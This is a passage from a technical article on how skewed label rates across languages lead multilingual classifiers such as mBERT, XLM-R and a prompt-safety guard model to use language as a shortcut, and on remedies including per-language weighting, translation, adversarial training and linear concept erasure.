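The first task was XNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In the skewed training set, 50% of the French pairs were entailments, 33.3% were neutral and 16.7% were contradictions. In English, the shares of entailments and contradictions were swapped. The second task was to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews in six languages. In French, Spanish and Japanese, the share of reviews rose steadily from 6.7% for one star to 33.3% for five stars. In German, English and Chinese,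 it fell from 33.3% to 6.7% in the same steps. In both tasks, every label was equally common overall, and so was every language.

Jung and van der Plas then trained multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R and tested them on language-balanced test sets. They also trained a probe to identify the language of Wikipedia articles from each model's internal vectors. Random guessing would identify the language correctly 50% of the time for the two XNLI languages and 17% for the six Amazon languages. The table's last column refers to a correction for skew, explained below.

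| Measure | Balanced training | Skewed training | Skewed training with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI accuracy, mBERT | 81.0% | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| XNLI accuracy, XLM-R | 82.9% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Amazon accuracy, mBERT | 58.0% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Amazon accuracy, XLM-R | 59.6% | 58.6% | 59.4% |
| Language probe, XNLI, mBERT | 61.4% | 89.9% | 67.9% |
| Language probe, XNLI, XLM-R | 58.2% | 86.5% | 60.7% |
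| Language probe, Amazon, mBERT | 48.0% | 64.6% | 56.9% |
| Language probe, Amazon, XLM-R | 38.9% | 74.4% | 50.3% |

Skewed training lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.7 points and made the language much easier to identify from the vectors. The models' predictions on the balanced test sets also followed the skew. The mBERT model trained on skewed XNLI data predicted entailment for 32.8% of the French pairs and 23.1% of the English ones, although the correct share was 33.3% in both. On Amazon, mBERT predicted one star for 27.3% of German, English and Chinese reviews and 13.9% of French, Spanish and Japanese ones.

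The French and English shares of entailment differed by 33 points in the skewed training set but by only about 10 in the predictions. As in the worked example, language changes the prediction only in doubtful cases. In French, the skew makes entailment three times as likely as contradiction, but clear evidence from the content can outweigh this. The accuracy loss is modest for the same reason, and it could be larger on a harder task where the content gives weaker evidence.

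The loss is visible only because the test sets were balanced. On test data with the same skew as the training data, the language-only baseline would be 50% on XNLI instead of 33%, and 33% on Amazon instead of 20%. Jung and van der Plas do not report such a test, but they chose the best version of each model using a validation set with the training skew, which may have favoured versions that relied more on language.

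### Which words moved the predictions

Jung and van der Plas used SHAP to see how the skew changed the effect of individual words on the model's predictions. SHAP masks different combinations of tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimates how much each token raises or lowers the probability of a label. The model's probability for the full input is the sum of these contributions and a base value, the probability it gives when every token is masked.

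They calculated SHAP values for the same texts with the balanced model and the skewed model. Using the balanced model's values, they sorted the tokens into those that raised the label's probability by more than 0.01, those that lowered it by more than 0.01, and neutral ones in between, which made up about 60% of tokens. They then added up the differences between the two models' values in each group and averaged the totals by language.

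Neutral tokens, which had almost no effect on the balanced model's predictions, influenced the skewed model's predictions simply because they were French or English. On XNLI, neutral French tokens raised the probability of entailment and lowered that of contradiction, while neutral English tokens did the opposite. The tokens that had been informative in the balanced model lost some of their influence.

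The loss of influence is weaker evidence than the change in neutral tokens. Tokens chosen because one model gives them extreme values will usually get less extreme values from a second model, even if its training data are no worse. The same weakening appeared after the correction for skew. The difference between languages in the neutral tokens has no such simple explanation, and it was minimal after the correction.

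The balanced and skewed Amazon models also had very different base values (the probability a model gives a label when the whole text is masked) for five stars, which shifted all the comparisons for that label. Jung and van der Plas addressed this by training further models to give every label the same base value. This did not reduce accuracy, and it made the comparisons easier to interpret.

### Weighting the labels

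The correction in the table's last column multiplies each training example's error by a weight, which changes how much that example counts toward the model's total error. The usual method gives larger weights to examples with rare labels, but it would have had no effect in these experiments because each label was equally common overall. Jung and van der Plas therefore calculated the weights separately for each language.

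Let *n_l* be the number of texts in language *l*, *n_{c,l}* the number of those with label *c*, and *C* the number of labels. Each text with label *c* in language *l* gets the weight *w_{c,l}*, so together these texts have a weight of *w_{c,l}* × *n_{c,l}*. We want this total to be the same for every label in the language. We also want the language as a whole to keep its original influence, so the totals should add up to *n_l*. Each label must then have a total of *n_l* / *C*, which gives

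*w_{c,l}* = *n_l* / (*C* × *n_{c,l}*)

For the French XNLI pairs, *C* is 3.

| Label | Share of French pairs | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1/2 | 1 / (3 × 1/2) = 0.67 | 1/3 |
| Neutral | 1/3 | 1 / (3 × 1/3) = 1 | 1/3 |
| Contradiction | 1/6 | 1 / (3 × 1/6) = 2 | 1/3 |

In English, entailment has a weight of 2 and contradiction has a weight of 0.67. After weighting, all three labels count equally in both languages, so a classifier can no longer reduce its error by predicting the label from the language alone.

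The same formula reverses the result of the earlier two-language example, in which 90% of texts in A are unsafe. Unsafe texts in A get a weight of 1 / (2 × 0.9) = 0.56 and safe ones a weight of 5. Of the 130 texts in A whose content points to "safe", 90 are unsafe and 40 are safe. Their weighted totals are 50 and 200, so the best guess for these texts changes from "unsafe" to "safe". The classifier now follows the content in both languages and scores 80% on both skewed and balanced test sets. On live data with the original skew, that is 10 points below the language rule, which matters if the skew reflects the real world.

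Weighting recovered about half of the lost accuracy with mBERT and most of it with XLM-R. The exact proportions are uncertain, since each setting has a single score and the 1.2-point gain for mBERT on XNLI is only about 80 of 6,600 test pairs. But accuracy improved in all four comparisons. The probe results also moved back towards those of the balanced models, except that on the Amazon reviews the probe identified the language slightly better from the weighted XLM-R model (41.2%) than from the skewed one (38.1%). Two other remedies, one of them gradient reversal, stopped the models from learning.

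Weighting takes little compute and adds no new text, but it depends on having enough examples of every label in every language. The largest weight in the XNLI experiment was 2, and the training set had over 500,000 pairs. If a language had 9,000 disinformation pages and ten trustworthy ones, each trustworthy page would get a weight of about 450. A model could then reduce the weighted error by memorising those ten pages, without learning what makes a page trustworthy. With no trustworthy pages, the formula would divide by zero.

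### When a language has only one label

This last situation occurs in *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025), a dataset of 6,980 claims about 4,982 images, collected from the articles of 22 fact-checking organisations. One task is to predict whether a claim is true or false. Fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods, so only 5.9% of the claims are true. Many organisations working in languages other than English never publish articles about true claims, so most of the true claims are in English or Portuguese, while languages such as Arabic have only false ones.

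The language-only baseline would probably miss a skew here. English accounts for 63.8% of the claims and Portuguese for 5.0%. Even if all the true claims were in these two languages, they would make up only about 9% of the claims there. Unless the true claims were concentrated in Portuguese, guessing by language would mean guessing "false" every time. AUC is more sensitive to the skew. If all the true claims were in English and Portuguese, a rule that ranked claims in those languages above all others would have an AUC of about 0.67 without using the claims' text or images.

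Geng and colleagues offer the task in four versions, with claims in English only or in all ten languages, and with original or "balanced" labels. To make the balanced versions, they took images that had appeared with misleading claims and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write true captions giving the real date, place, people and event. In a random half of the cases with a new caption, they replaced the false claim with that caption. This raised the share of true claims to 26.0%, so they are still a minority in the "balanced" versions.

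Their appendix explains the problems with each version:

| Version | Problem for training | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| English only, original labels | No synthetic captions or differences between languages | Suitable for training and testing |
| English only, balanced | Synthetic true claims have a recognisable style | Testing only |
| Ten languages, original labels | Language can predict the label | Don't use for training |
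| Ten languages, balanced | Both labels occur in every language, but the synthetic style remains | Don't use for training |

The style differences are easy to detect. Synthetic true claims average 109 characters, compared with 77 for real claims, and usually contain more names. The cue is especially strong in Arabic. No real Arabic claim in the collection is true, so every true Arabic claim in the balanced version must be synthetic, and a classifier that recognises the synthetic style could label all the Arabic claims correctly without checking any facts. Even when every language has both labels, the proportions can still differ between languages, so some of the original skew may remain.

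Geng and colleagues checked whether the synthetic style makes the balanced English version an easier test. They compared two models, each with and without evidence from the web, and found that F1 scores on the balanced and original versions differed by no more than 3 points. This supports using the balanced version to test models that haven't trained on it. The two models had no chance to learn that longer claims are usually true, so the result doesn't contradict the advice against training on the balanced version.

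### Translating only the harmful prompts

The skew in the Criteo and M4FC collections came from where the teams found their texts. Developers can also introduce skew when they add languages. *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, a small guard model that astroware released in 2026, screens prompts in 46 languages. Its developers generated training prompts in English and then translated them, but in an early design they translated only the harmful ones. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged harmless Chinese sentences with almost complete confidence, including one that said the weather was nice.

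This is the most extreme form of language-label skew. If the training set contains no safe Chinese text, the prior odds that a Chinese text is unsafe are infinite, and no evidence from the content can outweigh them. Per-language weights can't help, because there are no safe Chinese examples to weight. The developers had a reasonable motive, since the guard had been missing harmful prompts in other languages. But the flawed fix would have looked completely successful on a test containing only harmful prompts.

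For the final version, the developers translated harmless prompts too. The English data already paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and with much of the same vocabulary. The documentation gives the example of two questions about chlorine gas, one about making it to hurt people in an office and the other about its use in Syria, for a history class. Because both prompts in a pair were translated, the model couldn't infer the label from the language or the sensitive words. The developers also kept each pair and all its translations in the same part of the data, so that no pair was split between training and testing.

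### Checking the balance

The developers' own figures don't support their description of the result as roughly one harmful prompt for every safe one in each language. The table combines the harmful share of the data with the error rates astroware reports for the model. The European group also includes Turkish and Hebrew.

| Language group | Harmful share of data | Safe prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
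|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| European | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| African | 36.1% | – | – |

Only English has nearly equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have about three safe prompts for every harmful one. The developers attribute the remaining skew to translation models that refused to translate some harmful prompts, typically 5–20% in each language. But if a language started with equal numbers and lost 20% of its harmful prompts, 44% of the remaining prompts would still be harmful, so refusals can't account for a harmful share as low as 25.4%. A large set of ordinary harmless prompts contributes to the skew, making up 21.0% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean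 data and 7.9% of the English. Even without those prompts, the three languages have about two safe prompts for every harmful one.

The skew now runs in the opposite direction from the original mistake. Based on language alone, the odds that a prompt is harmful are about 2.4 times as high in English as in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The language-only baseline doesn't reveal this skew either, because most prompts in every group are safe. But a model that had learned the skew would need stronger evidence to block a Chinese prompt than an English one.

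The error rates don't follow this pattern. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have the lowest harmful share, yet the model flagged their safe prompts about as often as English ones. This is some evidence that translating both kinds of prompt fixed the earlier fault in Chinese. In the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, the model flagged roughly two-thirds of safe prompts. The developers partly blame a shortage of harmful examples, but three other groups have even lower harmful shares and far fewer false alarms. Such a shortage would also tend to make a model miss harmful prompts rather than flag safe ones. The model made both kinds of error most often in these two groups, which suggests that it is worse at interpreting their content, a problem that balancing the labels wouldn't solve.

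The card reports error rates by language group, so there is no separate figure for Chinese. The groups may also be narrower than their names suggest. If we give each of the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, an outside test set, its group's false-alarm rate, the average is exactly the card's overall rate of 23.9%. The same calculation reproduces the overall F1 score, which suggests that the figures come from that test. Hindi is its only Indic language and Thai its only Southeast Asian one, so the two worst results probably describe Hindi and Thai alone. The test includes no African languages, which would explain the gap in the table. Because the model's headline false-alarm rate of 4.3% comes from other benchmarks, the right comparison for these rates is the 22.1% for English in the same table.

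Balancing labels within each language would not guarantee equal error rates across languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested five moderation systems in 11 languages on implicit hate speech and harmless text, and found none that handled both well in any language. One trained classifier gave higher scores in some languages than in others, so with a single threshold its errors were mostly missed hate in some languages and mostly false alarms in others. HaloGuard also applies one threshold, 0.65, to every language.

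### New cues in the added texts

The synthetic claims in M4FC illustrate the main objection to balancing by adding text. Translations pose the same risk, because they have recognisable patterns of wording and structure, known as translationese. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes that simple classifiers can reliably tell translations from original texts. The best results at this task reviewed in *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) came from multilingual BERT, one of the models in Jung and van der Plas's experiments. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier for English text recognised machine translations 90% of the time without having seen any in training.

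Whether this matters depends on which texts the developer translates. In the two-language example, A has 450 unsafe texts and 50 safe ones. Suppose the developer adds 400 safe texts translated from another language. A now has 450 texts with each label, and its language-only baseline is 50%. But all the translated texts are safe, while 90% of the original ones are unsafe. A classifier that labels translations "safe" and originals "unsafe" would be right for 850 of the 900 texts, or 94%. It would also label every message that people write in A themselves "unsafe", just as a classifier using the original language shortcut would.

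The classifier doesn't need to recognise translations perfectly. If it correctly identified 90% of the translated texts and 90% of the originals, it would treat 490 texts as original, and 405 of those (83%) would be unsafe. That is still enough to outweigh a content signal that is 80% reliable.

Translating both harmful and harmless prompts, as HaloGuard's developers did, largely avoids this. If every Chinese prompt in training is a translation, the fact that a prompt reads like one does not help predict its label. Small differences can remain, though. The developers ran an extra check on most translations of harmful prompts to confirm that the harmful intent had survived, but not on the harmless ones. If the check removed awkward translations only from the harmful prompts, fluency could become a weak cue.

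A model trained only on translations may also do poorly on real messages, and a translated test set can hide the problem. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on translated data adapt to the quirks of translation, which inflates their scores on tests with the same quirks. PolyGuardPrompts consists partly of machine translations, so HaloGuard's results on it may be too favourable.

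Translating everything into one language, as Criteo suggests, might not remove the shortcut. *Dialects of Translationese* notes that classifiers can reliably identify the source language of a translation. If Criteo translated all its pages into English, those from language 24 could still carry traces of the original language, and a classifier could learn the same shortcut from those traces. They would be a weaker cue than the original words, but the labels would be as skewed as before.

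*Translation Deserves Better* (2024) lists two proposed remedies for the effects of translation: including machine-translated sentences in training and tagging texts as original or translated. If a classifier's translated training texts are concentrated in one class, the tag would make matters worse, because it would directly give the model a cue that it otherwise has to detect.

Another option is to write new examples for each language. *SEA-Guard* (2026) argues that guard models built on translated English data often miss regional and cultural meaning, and describes a system of AI agents that generates safety data specific to Southeast Asia. Guard models trained on this data consistently outperformed existing ones at detecting regionally sensitive content. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses templates with slots for local groups, institutions and events. The slots can take harmful or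 harmless content, so each harmful prompt can be paired with a harmless one that has the same surrounding wording. Generated text has a style of its own, as M4FC's captions show, but a classifier can't use that style to tell the labels apart if both come from the same templates.

Collecting real texts avoids the marks of translation and generation, but their source can become a cue. Criteo's disinformation came from 60 blocked sites and its trustworthy pages from a hand-picked list of reputable media. If the company balanced language 24 by adding articles from one respected newspaper, a classifier could learn that newspaper's house style. The added texts should therefore come from the same kinds of source as the texts they balance, and each source should include both labels.

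## The view that the model should not encode language

Even with the tags deleted, a model can tell the language from the words, and balancing the labels requires examples that a developer may not have. Another view is therefore that the developer should remove language from the model, or train the model so that encoding the language gives it no advantage.

A classifier built on a language model usually has two parts. An encoder turns the text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and a small final layer turns the vector into a label. If a text had a similar vector in every language, the final layer could not use the language to choose the label, however skewed the training labels were. Taking the vectors from a different layer of the encoder doesn't achieve this, since Martins and Dunn could identify the language at every layer.

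### Gradient reversal

Gradient reversal changes how the encoder learns. The developer attaches a second classifier to the encoder, which predicts the language from the same vector that the final layer uses to predict the label. Each training step then has three parts:

1. The training procedure measures the error of both predictions and calculates the gradients, which show how to adjust each of the model's internal numbers to reduce each error.
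2. It adjusts the final layer to predict the label better and the language classifier to predict the language better.
3. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the label error, but reverses the sign of the gradient from the language classifier, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes the language harder to predict.

In effect, the encoder minimises

label error − λ × language error

where λ sets how much weight the developer gives to hiding the language.

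A language classifier that is wrong every time on two languages still distinguishes them, because reversing its answers would make it right every time. Entropy maximisation, a related method, avoids this problem by training the encoder until the classifier gives every language the same probability. Kumar and colleagues use a similar target for their adversaries.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) describe such adversarial methods as notoriously hard to train. They cite earlier work in which the attached classifier could no longer detect an attribute, but a new classifier of the same design often could. Jung and van der Plas tried gradient reversal and entropy maximisation on their skewed data, and neither model learned the task at all.

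One possible reason is that the two goals conflict. In the two-language example, where 90% of texts in A and 10% of texts in B are unsafe, the language can be predicted from the correct label alone with 90% accuracy. An encoder can't remove all information about the language without also removing information about the label. But the skew in Jung and van der Plas's sentence-pair data was milder. There, the correct label would predict the language of only 67% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing, so unstable training may be the better explanation.

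### Linear erasure

Linear erasure leaves the encoder alone and edits its vectors afterwards. Ravfogel and colleagues' method, iterative nullspace projection, starts by training a linear probe to predict the language. Such a probe multiplies each number in the vector **x** by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights form a vector **w**, which is the direction from which the probe reads the language. The method then removes the part of every text's vector that lies along this direction:

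**x′** = **x** − [(**w** · **x**) / (**w** · **w**)] **w**

For example, if **x** is (3, 4) and **w** is (1, 0), **x′** is (0, 4). The probe's total is now zero for every text, so the probe can no longer tell languages apart. A new probe can usually detect the language along another direction, so the developer trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common language. The developer then retrains the classifier's final layer on the edited vectors, with the encoder frozen.

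Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors that encoded whether a word was associated with men or women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network, which can combine the vectors' numbers in more complicated ways, still scored 85.0%.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to do this in one step. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. LEACE therefore makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

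r(**x**) = **x** − **W**⁺**PW**(**x** − **μ**)

Here **μ** is the average of all the vectors. The matrix **W** rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, **P** keeps only the directions in which the languages' averages then differ, and **W**⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the difference between languages. With two languages, the formula simplifies to

r(**x**) = **x** − **δ** × [**δ**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹(**x** − **μ**)] / [**δ**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**δ**]

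where **δ** is the difference between the two languages' average vectors and **Σ** is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. LEACE removes only one direction for two languages, and at most ten for eleven.

Erasure can work very well when language has little to do with content. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used LEACE on summaries of Swiss court decisions. They took a summary in German or French and looked for the one with the most similar vector, which should have been the summary of the same decision in the other language. With the embedding model E5-base, the search found the right summary 17.8% of the time before erasure and 74.8% afterwards. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) instead splits embeddings into many small units and suppresses those associated with language, which also makes the embeddings of texts in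 different languages mix more.

*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) used LEACE to erase language information from a model, which reduced a language classifier's accuracy from at least 99% to chance. The model's ability to match images with text changed by at most 1.5 points, and removing the same number of random directions had about the same effect. So language can be erased without damaging content, but these were matching tasks with no skewed labels.

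### Language that remains after erasure

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the texts used to fit it. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) reports that language identification became clearly less accurate for the languages used to fit LEACE, but its accuracy stayed at almost 100% for six others, including German and Swahili. A developer would therefore have to refit LEACE whenever the classifier had to handle a new language.

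Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested a simpler kind of projection on four open-weight language models. Using mathematics problems translated into eleven languages, they found the main directions in which a problem's vector changed with the language, then removed these directions from the vectors of a second set of problems. When they removed ten directions, the accuracy of a frozen probe, trained on the original vectors to identify the language, fell to between 24% and 36% for three of the models but was still 94.6% for the fourth. A probe retrained on the edited vectors scored above 99.7% in every setting.

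The frozen probe's accuracy can fall just because the input has changed, which is also the weakness of deleting tags only at test time. Removing directions chosen without any information about language also lowered its accuracy substantially. The retrained probe is the better guide to a language shortcut, because a final layer trained on the edited vectors can also learn to use whatever remains. At the layers where the ten directions captured the least, more than half of the difference between translations in the second set remained.

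These probes show that language is present in the vectors, but not whether the models use it. Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023), in *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, tested whether they do by changing the language information and observing the effect on word prediction. They gave multilingual BERT and XLM-R sentences with a missing word, such as "I ate a [MASK]". They used iterative nullspace projection to find the directions that separated English from Spanish, Finnish, Hindi or Korean. They then pushed the vector for the missing word towards the other language, rather than just removing these directions.

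In multilingual BERT, this push made the original word less probable 98% of the time and its translation more probable equally often. In XLM-R, the figures were 99% and 92%. Words from a third language changed little. The correct translation didn't gain more than random words from its language, so the push changed the language of the prediction without preserving the meaning. These models evidently use language when predicting words, so it is plausible that a classifier built on them would too.

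In the same experiment, it took about 32 rounds of erasure to get the language probe down to chance in XLM-R, and by then the model's most likely words were gibberish. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore stopped after four rounds in their main experiment and accepted that some language information remained. A classifier doesn't need to predict missing words, so it might tolerate more erasure, but the 32 rounds clearly removed more than the language.

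### Erasure when language predicts the label

Even a perfectly fitted eraser can remove content when the labels are skewed. Suppose each text's vector in the two-language example has two numbers. The first is a content score that averages 1 for unsafe texts and 0 for safe ones in both languages. The second is 1 for texts in language A and 0 for texts in language B.

Once the label is known, the content score gives no further information about the language. But because 90% of texts in A are unsafe, the average score is 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. LEACE has to make these averages equal, so it subtracts 0.4 from the content score of every text in A and adds 0.4 to every score in B. It also sets the second number to 0.5 for every text.

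| Text | Share of all texts | Average content score | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unsafe | 45% | 1 | 0.6 |
| A, safe | 5% | 0 | −0.4 |
| B, unsafe | 5% | 1 | 1.4 |
| B, safe | 45% | 0 | 0.4 |

Erasure reduces the gap between the two common kinds of text from 1 point to 0.2. If the scores are normally distributed and a cut-off of 0.5 classified 80% of texts correctly before erasure, the best linear classifier after erasure is right on 60% of the skewed test set and 75% of the balanced one. Weighting the labels within each language gave 80% on both.

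Language still affects the result, but now in the opposite direction. A text in A counts as unsafe only if its original content score is above 0.9, while the threshold for a text in B is 0.1. The guard model would miss 43% of the unsafe texts in A, the language in which most unsafe texts are written.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. If a label and another attribute are associated, making the attribute linearly undetectable across the whole collection either removes all linear information about the label from the vectors or leaves the attribute linearly detectable among items with the same label. In the table, for example, unsafe texts average 0.6 in A and 1.4 in B.

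He and colleagues worked with images, including chest X-rays with nearly the same skew as this example. A collapsed lung was present in 88% of the X-rays that showed a chest tube and 11% of those that didn't. After LEACE erased the tube from the vectors, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, and linear classifiers were worse at making the diagnosis than before.

Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar loss in text. They trained classifiers to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English rather than Standard American English. They reversed the shares for sad tweets. The gap in the table is the difference between the two dialects in how often the classifier recognised a given sentiment.

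| African American English among happy tweets | Accuracy before erasure | Accuracy after erasure | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 19 points | 16 points |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 29 points | 22 points |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 38 points | 24 points |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 45 points | 15 points |

Accuracy before erasure rises with the skew, which suggests that the test tweets were skewed in the same way and that the classifier benefited from using the dialect. Losing that benefit should bring accuracy back to roughly 76%, the score without skew. With the two strongest skews, accuracy fell about ten points below that, so erasure probably also removed information about sentiment.

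A better formula for the projection doesn't necessarily help. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed a version of LEACE that preserves the covariance between the vectors and the label. But they proved that if the developer retrains a linear final layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), every method that removes the same directions gives the same predictions, because the final layer can compensate for differences between the edited vectors.

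Choosing different directions to remove can help. The method from He and colleagues compares the groups only among items with the same label. In the worked example, the content score doesn't differ between languages once the label is fixed, so this method removes the language number and keeps the content. The classifier then scores 80% on both test sets. On the X-rays, the method recovered most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE had lost with linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues had also trained each probe on tweets with a single sentiment and still lost accuracy, perhaps because their method removes many more directions.

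Comparing languages within each label requires examples of both labels in every language, and He and colleagues set a minimum of 50 examples for each combination of language and label. A developer with these examples can instead weight the labels, which is simpler. Neither method works if one language has only unsafe texts.

The developer could instead fit an eraser on other texts in which language and label are unrelated, such as translations of the same sentences. This keeps the eraser from treating unsafe content as part of the language, but it may miss language cues in the classifier's own texts, as happened when Punglia and colleagues fitted an eraser on one set of problems and applied it to another.

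### Same-language batches

Another approach leaves language in the vectors but stops training from rewarding its use. It applies to contrastive learning, in which a model learns by comparing texts instead of assigning each one a label. Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025), in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, used it to recognise authors by their style. Their training data had two texts by each author, and the model learned to give these similar vectors and to give texts by different authors dissimilar ones. For each text in a batch, the error is

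−log [ exp(*s*⁺/τ) / Σ exp(*s*⁻/τ) ]

where *s*⁺ is the similarity to the same author's other text, each *s*⁻ is the similarity to a text by a different author in the batch, and τ is a constant, here 0.1.

Both texts by an author were always in the same language. In a batch with many languages, the model can therefore reject most of the other authors by language alone. It soon learns nothing more about style from those comparisons, because a text with a similarity of 0 adds only exp(0) = 1 to the sum, while one with a similarity of 0.8 adds exp(8), or about 3,000.

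Kim and colleagues filled each batch with texts in one language, so that language no longer distinguished the authors. They trained the model with and without this change and measured how often the correct author was among the eight closest matches.

| Test texts | Mixed batches | Same-language batches |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages seen in training | 49.8% | 56.0% |
| Languages not seen in training | 32.8% | 39.2% |
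| English, types of text seen in training | 20.5% | 19.9% |
| English, types of text not seen in training | 15.5% | 17.8% |

The improvement in unseen languages is especially encouraging, because the model can't have memorised how those authors write. But the gains don't show that the vectors contain less language information, since this training doesn't penalise the model for encoding it.

Batching texts by language would not stop an ordinary classifier from using language as a shortcut. Training calculates the error for each text separately, so predicting the label from the language reduces the total error whatever else is in the batch. A developer could use contrastive learning to separate safe texts from unsafe ones in the same language, but this again requires safe and unsafe texts in every language.

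### Translating everything into one language

Translation aims to remove language information from the input, as erasure does from the model's vectors. The developer translates every text into one language, such as English, both in training and in use. This removes the original words and script and requires no access to the model's vectors. But translation errors become part of the input, and the translated text can still reveal its original language.

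In *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation*, Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht (2021) tested how well a classifier can identify the source language of text machine-translated into English. They used Google's and Microsoft's services to translate sentences from nine languages, and added original English sentences as a tenth class. They trained a simple classifier on short sequences of characters. For texts of 5 to 50 words, the classifier was right 34% of the time with Google's translations and 44% with Microsoft's, compared with 10% for random guessing. For texts of more than 1,000 words, accuracy exceeded 99%.

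The classifier recognised untranslated English much more easily than the translations. In the short texts from the Google experiment, it correctly identified 178 English documents but only 57 translated from German, 72 from Dutch and 86 from Spanish. A classifier can therefore still pick out the English texts when everything else has been translated.

Some of the accuracy probably comes from subject matter. Murauer and colleagues used different news, web and Wikipedia texts for each language, so translations from Japanese may mention Japan more often. For a language shortcut, this hardly matters, since a classifier can use the topic as easily as odd phrasing. Their results also describe older translation systems. Newer ones may make the source language harder to detect, although *Dialects of Translationese*, from 2026, still describes it as reliably identifiable.

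Whether these traces can sustain the shortcut depends on text length. In the two-language example without tags, a classifier follows the language instead of the content once it can identify the language more than 87.5% of the time. When Murauer and colleagues reduced the task to original English and one other language, accuracy on short texts translated by Microsoft was just over 85%. Translation might therefore suppress the shortcut in short messages, but probably not in long documents.

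## The view that language can be legitimate evidence

A fourth view is that a classifier should sometimes use the language of a text, whereas removing tags, balancing labels and erasing language from a model all assume that it should not. Language can determine what a word means, and it can also indicate how likely a label is before anyone has read the text. The first argument is much harder to dispute than the second.

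### Language settles what some words mean

Like "bus" in Hindi and English, "gift" has different meanings in English (a present) and German (poison). A filter for messages about poisons can't classify that word on its own unless it knows the language. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) tested five language models on such words, which look alike in English and in Spanish, French or German but differ in meaning. The models often did worse than random baselines at telling the meanings apart.

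Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, found a similar problem with whole phrases. Italians use "porca puttana", which literally combines "pig" with an insult to women, as an all-purpose exclamation. Nozza trained multilingual BERT to detect hatred of women in English and Spanish tweets, then tested it on Italian ones. The model misclassified all 276 harmless test tweets containing the phrase. A model trained on Italian correctly classified 99% of the tweets containing this phrase or a similar one. Adding 1% of the Italian training data, about 25 tweets, raised the first model's F1 score from 0.44 to 0.66.

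The 99% may overstate how well the Italian model works, though. The tweets came from keyword searches, and every test tweet with "porca puttana" was harmless, so a model could score well by treating the phrase as a sign that a tweet is harmless.

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, compared separate hate speech classifiers for 14 languages with a single classifier trained on all of them. About half of the training texts in each language were hateful, so a text's language was little help in predicting its label. The single classifier's F1 score was lower than the separate classifiers' by 16 points in Persian and Malay, 13 in Bengali and 12 in Hindi, but 2 to 5 points higher in English, French, German and Spanish. When the team trained classifiers on smaller groups of languages, such as Hindi, Urdu and Bengali, no language scored lower than it had with its own classifier,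 although they chose the groups using results on the same test data.

One set of rules for hate speech therefore seems to work badly for some languages. This doesn't prove that a classifier needs a language tag, because the single classifier could already recognise the language from the words. The datasets also came from different teams that defined hate speech somewhat differently, which may explain part of the loss.

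A classifier that uses language in this way is not taking a language shortcut. In terms of Bayes' rule, the language changes the probability of the words given each label, but not the prior probability of each label.

### Label rates that really differ

The more contentious argument is that a classifier should also use the starting probabilities, which can differ by language. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages from a single day in September 2022. Annotators judged 1.0% of the German tweets and 0.3% of the Indonesian ones hateful, or roughly 200 tweets against 60, which is too large a difference to be chance.

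Suppose the content of a tweet is 100 times as probable if the tweet is hateful as if it isn't. If the odds that a German tweet is hateful start at 1 to 99, one with this content has a 50% chance of being hateful. An Indonesian tweet with the same content has a 23% chance, because its starting odds are lower. A moderator with time to check only one of them should choose the German tweet, but a classifier that ignored language couldn't rank it higher. Criteo's disinformation was also much more common in one language.

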